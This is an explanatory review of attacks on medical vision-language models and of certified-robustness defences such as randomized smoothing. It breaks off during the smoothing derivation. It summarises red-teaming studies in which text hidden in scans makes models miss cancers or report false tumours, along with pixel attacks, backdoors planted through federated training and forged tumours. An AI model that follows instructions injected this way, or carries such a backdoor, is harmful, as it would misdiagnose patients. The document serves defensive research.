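# Certified robustness for medical vision-language models: evidence, limits and the clinical case for provable guarantees

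## What are medical vision-language models, and what does it mean to certify one?

A medical vision-language model (Med-VLM) is a neural network trained on medical images paired with text, such as chest X-rays with their radiology reports. Depending on its design, it can classify a new image, find matching reports, answer questions about a scan or draft the report itself. *Vision Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reviews models for all these tasks. Like other neural networks, Med-VLMs can make mistakes when someone deliberately makes a small change to the input. Certified robustness methods prove, for a given input, that no change up to a stated size can alter the model's output.

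### Two designs

The first design is the image-text classifier. It follows CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (Nirala, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) explains that training rewards the model when an image and its own caption have similar embeddings and penalises it when an image's embedding is close to that of another image's caption.

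Suppose a pathologist wants to classify a small patch of a tissue slide stained with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). The user writes one sentence per possible label, such as "An H&E image patch of Tumor", and the text encoder embeds each sentence. The image encoder embeds the patch. The model then computes the cosine similarity between the image and each sentence, which Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, write in this form:

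sⱼ = f(x)·g(tⱼ) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖g(tⱼ)‖)

Here f(x) is the embedding of image x and g(tⱼ) is the embedding of the j-th label sentence. A softmax function turns the similarities into probabilities. It multiplies each similarity by a constant, takes the exponential and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose the similarities are 0.31 for tumour, 0.27 for normal tissue and 0.22 for immune cells, and the constant is 50. The probabilities are then about 87%, 12% and 1%, so the model outputs "tumour".

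Because the labels are sentences, a user can add or reword them without retraining anything. This complicates certification. Nirala and colleagues point out that the full classifier does not exist until someone has chosen the sentences, so a proof for one wording does not automatically hold for another. *PathLang* (2026), a benchmark for pathology models, notes that clinicians routinely express the same diagnosis through different synonyms and descriptions, and that models of this design are sensitive to such choices.

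The second design is the generative model, such as Google's MedGemma, which writes its answer word by word. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), the smaller version passes the image through an encoder and feeds the result to a language model along with the user's question. In one test, the model grades the severity of diabetic retinopathy from a photograph of the back of the eye, choosing from five options that range from "none" to "proliferative". The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the first version chose correctly in 64.9% of cases and its successor in 76.8%. The successor also reads CT and MRI volumes as a series of up to 85 slices. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) announced the newest version on 3 December 2026, for developers who want to build clinical tools.

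The designs can share an image encoder. MedGemma's encoder, MedSigLIP, can also work without the language model as an image-text classifier, so an alteration that misleads the encoder is a problem for both MedGemma and the classifier.

### Perturbations and threat models

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, usually too small for a person to notice, chosen to make the model wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines the altered image as one that is close to the original under some measure of distance and that the classifier labels incorrectly.

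Attackers usually find such images with projected gradient descent (PGD). They compute the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the loss, and the attackers shift all the pixels slightly in that direction. If the total change exceeds the permitted size, they reduce it to the limit. They then repeat these steps, sometimes thousands of times.

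How much damage a perturbation can do depends on the threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, is allowed to change and wants. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and knows its defences. Anyone who downloads an open model such as MedGemma is in that position. A black-box attacker has to either send inputs and look at the outputs, or craft the perturbation on a different model and hope it also works on the target. Some attackers want a particular wrong answer, such as "no tumour", while others want any wrong answer.

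### Measuring the size of a change

"Small" needs a number, and two measures dominate the literature. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes. Take a grey image of four pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and alter it in two ways:

| Image | Pixel values | L∞ norm of the change | L2 norm of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
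| Original | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | – | – |
| Every pixel slightly brighter | 0.25, 0.45, 0.65, 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| One pixel clearly brighter | 0.20, 0.40, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The two changes are the same size in the L2 norm, but the second is twice as large as the first in the L∞ norm, and an L∞ limit of 0.05 would exclude it.

The gap widens with the number of pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, contains 150,528 values. Shifting every value by one brightness level out of 255 gives an L∞ norm of about 0.004 and an L2 norm of about 1.5. Changing only two values from black to white gives about the same L2 norm. A proof that covers every change up to an L2 norm of 1.0 covers simultaneous changes to all values only up to about two thirds of one brightness level. A radius therefore means little without its norm, image size and pixel scale. Definitions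 can also differ between papers. Athalye and colleagues divide their L2 distances by the number of pixels, so their figures are not directly comparable with the ones above.

### Why surviving known attacks proves little

Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unaltered images. Empirical robustness is its accuracy under the particular attacks that have been tried, so it depends heavily on the choice of attacks. Kim and Um re-tested a 2025 defence for CLIP on a set of everyday photographs. Its accuracy was 90.5% on clean images, 78.8% under a one-step attack, and 26.3% under a 100-step attack with four times the budget. Because the two attacks differed in both number of steps and budget, the experiment doesn't show which did more harm. Kim and Um's own defence scored 80.6% under the stronger attack, but that result is also empirical, and a later attack may lower it.

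Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one working method to break a defence, while its designer has to show that no method can break it. A list of failed attacks, however long, does not show this.

Their 2018 study is the standard example. They examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that were supposed to withstand white-box attackers but came without a proof. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. These defences left the model's weaknesses in place but made the gradient useless for guiding attacks like PGD. Some cleaned the image with an operation that has no gradient. Others added randomness, or ran the image through so many steps of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded.

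The attackers found a way around each trick. When a clean-up step had no gradient, they ran it as normal but computed the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged. This is a fair approximation because a clean-up step is supposed to change the image very little. When a defence used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partially, each under the threat model its designers had chosen. Adversarial training, which teaches the model on attacked images, did not fail in this way, although accuracy under attack was only 47% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs.

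Researchers have known all this for eight years, and the pattern persists. One example is diffusion purification, a defence that adds noise to an image and then uses an image-generating model to remove it, in the hope of removing the perturbation too. Its designers reported 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes two later re-tests. One used full gradients and found an accuracy of about 46.84%. The other removed the protection that randomness gives the defender and found 16.8%. This second re-test assumes a stronger attacker, so it does not refute the original figure under the original assumptions.

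*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) retests a purification defense using exact gradients. Purification runs through a long chain of steps, and storing them all to compute an exact gradient takes more memory than most evaluators had, so the original test used an approximation. Du and colleagues saved only the intermediate images and recomputed each step when they needed it. Under the same L∞ limit, accuracy fell to 42.75%.

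Things other than gradients can also mislead an evaluator. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined a defence that gives every real class a "dummy" twin. The model learns to assign attacked images to the twin of their true class, and the system then converts the twin back to the correct label. Standard attacks push the image away from the true class and into the twin, so the system still labels it correctly. When Yu and colleagues attacked the class and its twin together, measured robustness on CIFAR-10 dropped from 58.61% to 29.52% at the same L∞ limit.

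Simple defences do even worse. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested JPEG compression on 60 web-shop pages. Accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did. The sample is small, but the drop is too large to blame on chance.

None of these experiments used medical images, but the attacks don't depend on what the picture shows, so scans are probably vulnerable too. Larger systems are still vulnerable. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) misled leading commercial models with techniques that researchers have known for a decade. They call robustness to such images a "still largely unsolved" problem.

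### What a certificate proves

A certificate replaces the list of attacks with a proof. For a classifier f, an image x and a radius R, it establishes that

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ < R

The proof covers every δ of size up to R, so it holds against any attack that stays within that limit, including PGD and attacks not yet invented. The largest R for which the proof holds is the image's certified radius, which usually varies from image to image.

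Nirala and colleagues sort the methods into two groups. The first traces how far a change at the input can spread through each layer of the network, which takes too much computation for large models. The second, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the image and derives a certified radius from how strongly the predictions agree. It scales to models like CLIP, but the certificate has a small, chosen probability of being wrong.

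The guarantee applies only to changes within the stated set. *TARO* (2026), a paper on purification, describes an attack that makes smooth, natural-looking changes without any norm limit. The attack reduced the accuracy of two standard purification defences to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. A certificate with a small L2 radius would still be valid, but it would not protect against changes that exceed that radius.

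Researchers summarise results on a test set with certified accuracy, the share of images that the model both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. If a model labels eight of ten tissue patches correctly, and five of those eight have a certified radius of at least 0.5, its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 50%. A misclassified patch with a certified radius of 1.2 would add nothing to the score, although its certificate is just as valid as the others.

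For a generative model, even "the same output" needs to be defined. Seferis, Wu and colleagues note in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that the theory of smoothing is well understood for labels, whereas these models produce sequences of words. Two reports can give the same diagnosis with hardly a phrase in common, and two otherwise identical reports can disagree because one contains the word "no".

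### Stability is not correctness

A certificate guarantees that a model's answer stays the same when the image changes a little. That answer may still be wrong, as it was for the misclassified patch with the large radius, because the proof does not use the true diagnosis. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* correctly describes certification as determining whether a prediction changes under transformations of the input.

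Other authors use these terms more loosely. Nirala and colleagues write of "certificates of correctness", and Seferis and colleagues introduce smoothing as a technique to "ensure the correctness" of models, but a certified diagnosis can still be wrong. Yu and colleagues write that a standard suite of attacks "certifies" a defence at 58.61%, a figure they go on to halve, but attacks cannot certify a defence.

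The difference is clear in the extreme case of a program that ignores the scan and always answers "normal". No perturbation can change its output, so every image has an infinite certified radius. If 90 of 100 patients in the test set are healthy, the program's certified accuracy is 90% at every radius, even though it misses all ten sick patients.

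## Which attacks on these models have been shown to work?

Researchers have made Med-VLMs give wrong answers by altering pixels, hiding instructions in images, rewording questions, adjusting how an image is displayed, corrupting training data and adding tumours to scans. The attacks differ in how much the attacker must know and how much of the image changes. A certificate with a small radius covers only a few of them.

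Most studies report an attack success rate, usually the share of correct answers that become wrong under attack. Some instead count missed tumours or have a language model grade the answers, so rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

### Pixel perturbations

Attackers do best when they have the model's weights. In *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025) altered images of 18 confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, pathology, endoscopy and dermatology. With full access to MedGemma, their attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. Since MedGemma's weights are public, an attacker could use the same attacks on a hospital tool that runs it unmodified.

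Shiroshima and Takemoto also crafted perturbations on three stand-in models (OpenCLIP, BiomedCLIP and BLIP) and tested them on other models. The perturbed images misled GPT-5 in 44% of cases, MedGemma in 37%, Claude 4.1 Opus in 17% and Claude 4 Sonnet in 6%. These rates are rough because there were only 18 cases. If each case counts once, 6% is a single image, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 runs from about 25% to 66%. The study shows that perturbations can transfer to models whose internals the attacker has never seen, but the sample is too small to rank those models.

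A black-box attacker can also query the target itself. *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, assumes that the attacker sees the next-token scores, the numbers from which a generative model picks its next word. The researchers could not compute the gradient, so they estimated a useful direction from how the scores responded to small trial changes. They also restricted the perturbation to smooth, large-scale patterns, which left fewer possibilities to search.

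The attack flipped more than 40% of previously correct answers on MedXpertQA, a benchmark of difficult medical questions. The targets were two sizes of MedGemma and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL, and the images included radiology, pathology and ECGs. The attack worked better when it could alter colour than when it could alter only brightness, so greyscale X-rays may be somewhat safer than stained tissue slides.

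The questions were multiple-choice, so the attacker only had to push one option's score above another's. Steering a full written report is probably harder. A hospital can hide the scores in its software, which would block this attack but not attacks transferred from another model.

An attacker may not know what the doctor will ask about the image. *SPARTA* (Hanif, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) therefore optimised each perturbation against a text prompt that the algorithm kept adjusting to make the attack fail. The average success rate across three Med-VLMs and four sets of questions was 67%. The comparison method reached 62%, so perturbations seem to work fairly well across different questions without this refinement.

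Perturbations are easier to spot on a grey scan than on a colourful photograph, so the attack in *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) left the diagnostically important region untouched. A segmentation model outlined that region, and the attack altered only patches of the background, by at most 16 brightness levels out of 255. It also pushed the vision-language model's attention away from the lesion and towards those patches. The researchers crafted the perturbations on four versions of CLIP and tested them on six other models, using 1,000 images.

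A language model graded each attacked answer from 0 to 1, giving high marks to diagnoses that were wrong but plausible. The average score was 0.79 for InternVL, 0.75 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.68 for BioMedLlama-Vision, a medical model. Two models that reason before answering had lower averages, about 0.47 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.39 for MedVLM-R1. In one example, a model that had reported a possible brain tumour described the attacked scan as completely normal.

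These grades don't measure how many diagnoses were wrong, and some of the paper's figures conflict. The text gives 0.225 as the best combined score of any earlier attack on GPT-5, but the results table lists one at 0.33. A smaller test on 100 chest X-rays is easier to interpret because success meant a wrong class. In that test, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against BioMedLlama-Vision. Ghosh and colleagues expect the attack to work less well on pathology slides, which have little background to alter.

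All these attacks use small perturbations, but these can still be too large for a certificate to cover. If the background patches covered a tenth of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, changing every value in them by 16 levels would produce a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 7.7. At 4 levels, where the attack still scored 0.43 on Qwen2.5-VL, the norm would be about 1.9. A certificate with an L2 radius of 1.0 would cover neither change.

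In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) trained a CLIP classifier on PathMNIST, a collection of small images of colorectal tissue. A one-step attack with an L∞ limit of 0.01, the weakest they tried, cut accuracy from 84.7% to 28.5%. The perturbation had an L2 norm of 3.9.

The paper's ten-step PGD attack should have done more damage with the same perturbation limit, yet accuracy stayed at 37.8%. The steps were probably too short. Ten steps of 0.0006 can move a pixel by at most 0.006, which is below the limit, so the paper's PGD results likely understate the danger.

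### Instructions hidden in images and prompts

Models that can read text in an image may also follow it as an instruction. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* defines prompt injection as an attack in which the model interprets an input as instructions rather than data. The instructions can be in the typed prompt or in the image.

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, ran 594 such attacks on four models. They used 18 images, all showing confirmed cancers, and injected instructions to report that the organ looked healthy. They placed the instruction in the prompt, in the image itself or in another image shown just before it. Every model missed far more cancers:

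| Model | Cancers missed without injection | Cancers missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Some of the injected text was tiny or almost the same colour as its surroundings, so a person would probably overlook it. Hiding the text in these ways made little difference to how well the attack worked on GPT-4o and Reka Core. The faint text worked much less well on the two Claude models, perhaps because they could not read it.

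Clusmann and colleagues also tried two defences, separately and together. One told the model to behave ethically, and the other had a second copy of the model check the first one's answer for malicious content. Neither defence helped three of the four models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instruction reduced the share of injections that succeeded from 64.8% to 27.8%.

Every image showed a cancer, so the study could not test whether an injection makes a model report disease in a healthy patient. Two of the four models also missed more than a third of the cancers without any attack, which makes them poor candidates for clinical use. Newer models have since replaced all four.

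Replacing them has not solved the problem. Shiroshima and Takemoto ran similar injections on a set of 18 cancers with the same mix of image types. The injections succeeded 38% of the time against MedGemma, 48% against Claude 4 Sonnet, 57% against GPT-5 and 69% against Claude 4.1 Opus. Claude 4.1 Opus had, however, resisted transferred pixel attacks much better than GPT-5. A hospital that chose a model for its resistance to one kind of attack could therefore be more exposed to another, although 18 cases are too few to be sure of the ranking.

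Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026), in *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, tested the opposite error on a larger scale. They asked ten models whether each of 600 brain MRI studies showed a tumour, and wrote false radiology text into the images. When the text was visible, all ten models reported a tumour in every healthy brain. When the text was invisible to human reviewers, the median model did so in 84% of healthy brains.

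The models were weak even without an attack. Their median specificity on clean images was 0.59, which means that the typical model reported a tumour in about 41% of healthy brains, and none had been validated for clinical diagnosis. Even so, the increase to 84% under attack is large. A warning in the prompt to distrust text in the image lowered the median to 67%, but three models still reported a tumour in every healthy brain.

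False on-screen text can also mislead models that interpret surgical video. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) gave four models 100 clips of operations and endoscopies, with tasks such as spotting a needle, a polyp or bleeding. False text shown throughout the clip reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 80%, the highest of the four, to 50%, and Qwen 2.5-VL's from 70% to 16%. Text that appeared only briefly at the start or end did less harm to most models. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes output a warning that the text did not match the video.

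In a further test on bleeding, the researchers disguised the false text as ordinary device information. GPT-o4-mini-high then recognised bleeding in 50% of the clips that showed it, down from 80%. A conspicuous overlay was no more effective than the disguised one. False claims of bleeding also worked. Qwen 2.5-VL correctly identified 70% of the harmless clips without the attack and 3% with it. Asking the models to reason step by step improved Qwen 2.5-VL's results but worsened GPT-o4-mini-high's. Each group contained only ten clips, so differences of 10 or 20 percentage points between models mean little.

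Whether a pixel certificate covers such text depends on how faint the text is. Suppose the letters occupy 2% of a 224 by 224 colour image. If they differ from the background by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the L2 norm of the change is about 1.1. If they differ by 0.5, the norm is about 27. A moderately large certificate could cover the first change but not the second.

### Misleading and reworded text

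The text that accompanies an image can cause errors even when it contains no hidden instruction. In *When Minor Edits Matter*, Medghalchi, Yazdani and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite questions about ultrasound images as a busy clinician might, with edits such as typos, shorthand, vague requests and ambiguous phrases. The rewritten questions exposed what the researchers call "realistic robustness gaps" in current Med-VLMs.

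Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, put numbers on a related problem. They showed models 1,000 chest X-rays with accompanying clinical text and asked whether each was normal, using four prompts that meant the same thing. They then measured agreement between the prompts with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance:

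| Model | Agreement across four equivalent prompts |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2 VL | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 | 0.75 |
| MedGemma | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.55 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 0.42 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.39 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.05 |

Medical training evidently doesn't guarantee consistency. MedGemma 1.5 was slightly more accurate than its predecessor but less consistent. These prompts were not adversarial, so an attacker who searched for the worst wording would presumably find larger effects.

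A stronger manipulation replaced the clinical text with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis. Accuracy fell from 83% to 18% for GPT-5, from 83% to 17% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 79% to 26% for MedGemma 1.5. Irrelevant text did less harm to the best models. Adding five old, unrelated reports, such as one on a knee X-ray, lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 86% to 84% but MedGemma 1.5's from 85% to 71%.

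The text was strong evidence in this test, since GPT-5 scored 83% from the text alone. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that the models simply ignored the evidence. A person who trusted such informative text would also go wrong when someone replaced it. The test was far simpler than a real diagnosis, because it had only two possible answers, normal and abnormal.

When Restrepo and colleagues swapped the image and kept the text, the result was more troubling for certification. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 83% to 82%, even though the new X-ray came from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. If replacing the whole image seldom changes the answer, small perturbations will seldom change it either. Such a model could have large certified radii because its output hardly depends on the image, as would a program that always answers "normal".

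### Display, compression and other ordinary processing

Before a model receives a scan, the scanner introduces slightly uneven brightness, viewing software converts measurements to shades of grey, and export tools resize and compress the image. *CoDA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses only changes of this kind. For each image, the attack searches for the combination of settings that most reliably produces a wrong label.

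The attack must keep the structural similarity between the original and altered images above 0.9 or 0.8, but has no norm limit. Structural similarity compares brightness, contrast and structure in small neighbourhoods, and equals 1 for identical images. The attacker needs the true label and a way to see how strongly the model favours each answer, but not the model's weights.

Chen and colleagues tested four medical image-text classifiers on 200 images each of brain MRI, chest X-ray and abdominal CT. Half of each set showed disease, so guessing would score 50%. The attacks had their strongest results against models that had done well on clean images. With the stricter similarity limit, Rad-CLIP's accuracy on chest X-rays fell from 85.5% to 33.5%, and BioMed-CLIP's on brain MRI fell from 81.5% to 56.5%. With the looser limit, their accuracies fell to 28.0% and 44.0%, respectively.

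The CT results are less informative because all four models scored between 50.0% and 57.5% on clean CT images, little better than chance. The attack cut UniMed-CLIP's score from 54.0% to 8.5%, which shows that the attacker could control the label, but the model had little diagnostic ability to begin with.

Changes to display settings caused much of the loss in accuracy. On their own, they reduced Rad-CLIP's accuracy on chest X-rays to 40.0%, compared with 28.0% for the full chain. Accuracy was 52.0% with only resizing and compression, and 68.0% with only uneven shading. The attacker used the worst settings it could find for each image, so these figures do not estimate how often ordinary variation in a hospital causes errors.

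A second model may not catch an altered image. The researchers asked several generative models whether clean and altered images could plausibly have come from a clinical scanner and its software. OpenAI's and Google's models did well on clean images and much worse on altered ones. The two medical models, MedGemma and Lingshu, got every altered image wrong.

Norms are a poor measure of how noticeable or harmful such changes are. Brightening an entire 224 by 224 pixel colour image by 0.05 is barely noticeable and clinically harmless, yet it has an L2 norm of about 19. *Prompt2Perturb (P2P)*, which attacks breast-ultrasound classifiers using an image-generating model, abandons fixed norm limits because they don't match what people notice.

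### Corrupted training and reference data

An attacker can also tamper with a model during training. Federated learning lets several hospitals train a shared model without exchanging images. Each hospital trains on its own data and sends the updated weights to a central server, which combines them. Someone who controls a computer at one hospital can use this process to plant a backdoor. The finished model then gives the attacker's chosen answer when an image contains a particular mark, called a trigger, and behaves normally otherwise.

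Fime and colleagues tested this attack on a general-purpose CLIP model with five simulated hospitals. When the server averaged the weights, the trigger worked on 99.9% of colorectal tissue images and 100% of kidney-cell images. However, accuracy on clean images fell from 84.7% to 18.7% for the tissue and from 59.0% to 32.1% for the cells. Neither accuracy nor the attack's success rate changed between the weak, medium and strong versions of the attack. The model was probably giving the same answer to every image, with or without the trigger, and any hospital would notice that before using it.

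The same experiment included FedProx, an alternative method that keeps each hospital's update close to the shared model. Accuracy on clean tissue images was about 76%, the same as without the attack, but the trigger still worked 51% to 56% of the time. This result is less dramatic but more worrying, because ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack. Another method, FedPer, leaves the final classification layer with each hospital and reduced the trigger's success on tissue images to about 10%.

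A certificate offers little protection against backdoors because it describes the model as trained, and it can be valid even if that model contains a backdoor. It would rule out a trigger only if the trigger's L2 norm were smaller than the certified radius. A white square of 10 by 10 pixels on a black background, for example, has an L2 norm of about 17.

Some systems look up similar cases or documents before answering, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation, and attackers can target that reference collection. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes an attack that corrupts the collection without changing the model. Its experiments used chest X-rays and pathology patches, but no CT, MRI or video. A certificate for the patient's image would not cover a change to the collection.

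### Adding and removing tumours

The most direct attack is to change what the scan shows. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) trained a pair of neural networks to add signs of lung cancer to CT scans or remove them. The program works without human help, redrawing a small block of the scan to match the surrounding tissue.

Three radiologists then read 70 altered and 30 authentic scans. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the cases with an added tumour and declared the patient healthy in 94% of the cases with a removed one. Even after being told about the tampering, the radiologists misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with an added tumour and 87% of those with a removed one. Lung-cancer screening software got every altered scan wrong. The software was not a Med-VLM, but a Med-VLM would face the same difficulty because the evidence in the scan is false.

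When an attacker adds a tumour to a scan, the hospital needs to know whether the file is the one the scanner produced. Robustness is the wrong remedy because a model that reports the added tumour has read the image correctly, and a model that failed to react to a new tumour would be useless.

The study had only three readers, covered one disease, and is now seven years old. Image-generating models have improved a great deal since then, so forging a convincing tumour has probably become easier.

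### Who would attack, and with what access?

Money is the most obvious motive. Mirsky and colleagues describe a patient who adds signs of an injury to their own scan to claim disability insurance, and a blackmailer who alters a few scans in a hospital's archive and demands payment to reveal which ones. Their other scenarios include forcing a politician out of office with a false cancer diagnosis, sabotaging research and murder. Clusmann and colleagues add insiders with a grudge and states engaged in cyber warfare.

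Each attack requires a different kind of access. A person who submits a scan with an insurance claim already controls the image, but an outsider has to reach it on its way to the model. Clusmann and colleagues point out that many scans arrive from external clinics, sometimes on unprotected discs, and that a malicious browser extension could alter a prompt before it leaves the hospital. For surgical video, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues consider the connection between the endoscope and the model the most likely weak point.

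Hospital networks may not be hard to enter. In a quick search in 2019, Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 image archives exposed to the internet. In a covert penetration test, they also attached a device to a CT scanner in a working hospital, then intercepted and altered its scans.

An intruder who can forge a tumour in a scan has little need for an invisible perturbation, because the forgery deceives the radiologist as well as the model. A perturbed image still shows the real anatomy to anyone who looks. Small perturbations make most sense when nobody checks the model's answer, or when the attacker expects someone to inspect the image later. Automated review of insurance claims could meet both conditions, since a dishonest claimant would want the software to approve the claim and an auditor to find an ordinary scan.

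Every success rate in this section comes from an experiment, so none indicates how often such attacks happen. The real incidents that the studies mention are of other kinds. Mirsky and colleagues cite data breaches and interruptions to medical services in 2018, and Zhang, Qadir and colleagues cite ransomware, which compromises millions of patient records each year. These incidents show that criminals enter hospital systems for money, but not that anyone has manipulated a model's diagnosis. Such manipulation would be hard to detect, because a small perturbation looks like noise and the wrong answer it causes looks like an ordinary mistake.

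### Which attacks a norm limit covers

Under a norm-bounded threat model, the attacker can add any perturbation up to a fixed size to the image but can change nothing else. In the table, "yes" means that the attack stays within such a limit, though the limit may be larger than the radius of a particular certificate.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Example result | Norm-bounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
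| Pixel perturbation using the weights | The weights and control of the image | Over 80% success on MedGemma (Shiroshima and Takemoto) | Yes |
| Pixel perturbation using queries | Next-token scores and control of the image | Over 40% of correct answers flipped (*Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization*) | Yes |
| Pixel perturbation crafted on another model | Control of the image | 6% to 44% success on four models (Shiroshima and Takemoto) | Yes |
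| Instruction written into the image | Control of the image | Tumour reported in 84% of healthy brains with invisible text (Akbasli and colleagues) | Only if the text is very faint |
| False clinical text | Control of the record or prompt | GPT-5's accuracy down from 83% to 18% (Restrepo and colleagues) | No |
| Rewording of the question | Control of the prompt | Agreement between equivalent prompts as low as 0.05 (Restrepo and colleagues) | No |
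| Display, shading and compression changes | Control of the processing, the true label and the model's scores | Rad-CLIP's accuracy on X-rays down from 85.5% to 28.0% (Chen and colleagues) | No |
| Backdoor planted in training | Control of one participating hospital | Trigger works 51% to 56% of the time with normal clean accuracy (Fime and colleagues) | No |
| Corrupted reference collection | Ability to add or alter entries | Demonstrated on chest X-rays and pathology patches (*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*) | No |
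| Added or removed tumour | Control of the scan | Radiologists deceived in 94% to 99% of cases (Mirsky and colleagues) | No |

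## How does randomized smoothing turn noisy predictions into a guarantee?

Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier's single answer with a majority vote over noisy copies of the image. The size of the winning class's lead determines the certified radius, which is how much the image can change with the prediction guaranteed to stay the same. Earlier researchers had proved weaker versions of this guarantee. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) established the largest radius that can be proved from the vote alone.

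The method needs only the labels the model predicts, so it works for networks of any size or design. In 2019 it was the only certified defence that worked on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories.

### From votes to a radius

The original model is the base classifier, f. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for every pixel value. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a σ of 0.25 typically shifts a value by about 64 levels out of 255. The smoothed classifier, g, outputs the label that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy:

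g(x) = the label c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling. Their certification procedure has four steps:

1. Classify a small batch of noisy copies, usually 100, and pick the most common label.
2. Classify a large fresh batch, often 10,000 or 100,000, and count how many copies receive that label.
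3. Use the count to compute a lower bound, pA, on the label's true probability. The chance that this bound is too high is at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If pA exceeds one half, return the label and a certified radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The fresh batch matters because a label may win the first batch partly by luck. Counting the same votes again would make its lead look more reliable than it is.

The general formula for the radius is

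R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where pB is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. It is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1.28 for 0.9 and about 2.33 for 0.99. In practice, most researchers assume that all the remaining votes could belong to a single rival, so that pB = 1 − pA. The formula then becomes

R = σΦ⁻¹(pA)

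The two formulas give the same radius when there are two labels, but the shorter one can give a smaller radius when there are more. Suppose σ is 0.25 and the true probabilities are 60% for tumour, 25% for normal tissue and 15% for immune cells. The general formula gives a radius of 0.12 and the shorter one gives 0.06. If the top two labels had probabilities of 45% and 30%, the general formula would still give a radius of 0.05, but the procedure above would abstain.

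Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies of a tissue patch receive the label "tumour" at σ = 0.25. The observed share is 0.99, and its lower bound at α = 0.001 is about 0.9865. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9865) is about 2.21, the radius is 0.25 × 2.21, or about 0.55. No change with an L2 norm below 0.55 can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, except in the rare case that the true share is below the lower bound. Using the observed 0.99 instead would give a radius of 0.58 but would ignore sampling error.

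The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. In a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, noise with σ = 0.25 has an L2 norm of about 97. Cohen and colleagues suggest that these large random changes "drown out" the attacker's small one.

### Why the worst case is a flat boundary

Adding noise to the original image x produces a distribution of noisy images, and adding it to an attacked image x + δ produces another. When δ is small, the two distributions overlap heavily. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that this overlap lets us use the vote around x to bound the vote around x + δ, whatever the model's architecture.

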